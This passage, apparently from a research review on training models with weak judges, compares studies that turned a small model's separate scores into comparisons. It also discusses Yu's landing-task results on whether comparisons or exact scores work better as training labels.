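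| Afzali and colleagues | The higher of two separate scores from a small model | No, comparisons throughout |
| Le and colleagues | The difference between a small model's two scores | No, comparisons throughout |
| Yu | The simulator, or a judge's rankings | Only with perfect labels |

In three of these studies, the weak model scored each response separately, and the researchers turned the two scores into a comparison. Their "weak comparisons" are closer to ranking by grades, with scores fine enough to avoid most ties. The studies' successes are therefore not evidence that a weak judge does better when it reads two responses side by side.

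Yu came closest to testing whether the format of the labels matters. With perfect labels, training on comparisons gave 262 in the landing task and training on exact scores gave 252, which Yu counted as equivalent under a rule fixed in advance. On three other tasks, the differences were not significant, but the runs varied too much to show that the formats were equally good. The student apparently loses little by training on comparisons when both kinds of label are correct. Yu could test which format is better when the labels come from a judge by repeating the left-side landing task with the judge's scores as the reward. Each run with rankings cost about $5, but scoring would cost more, because the judge can rank a group of flights in one call and may need up to eight to score it.
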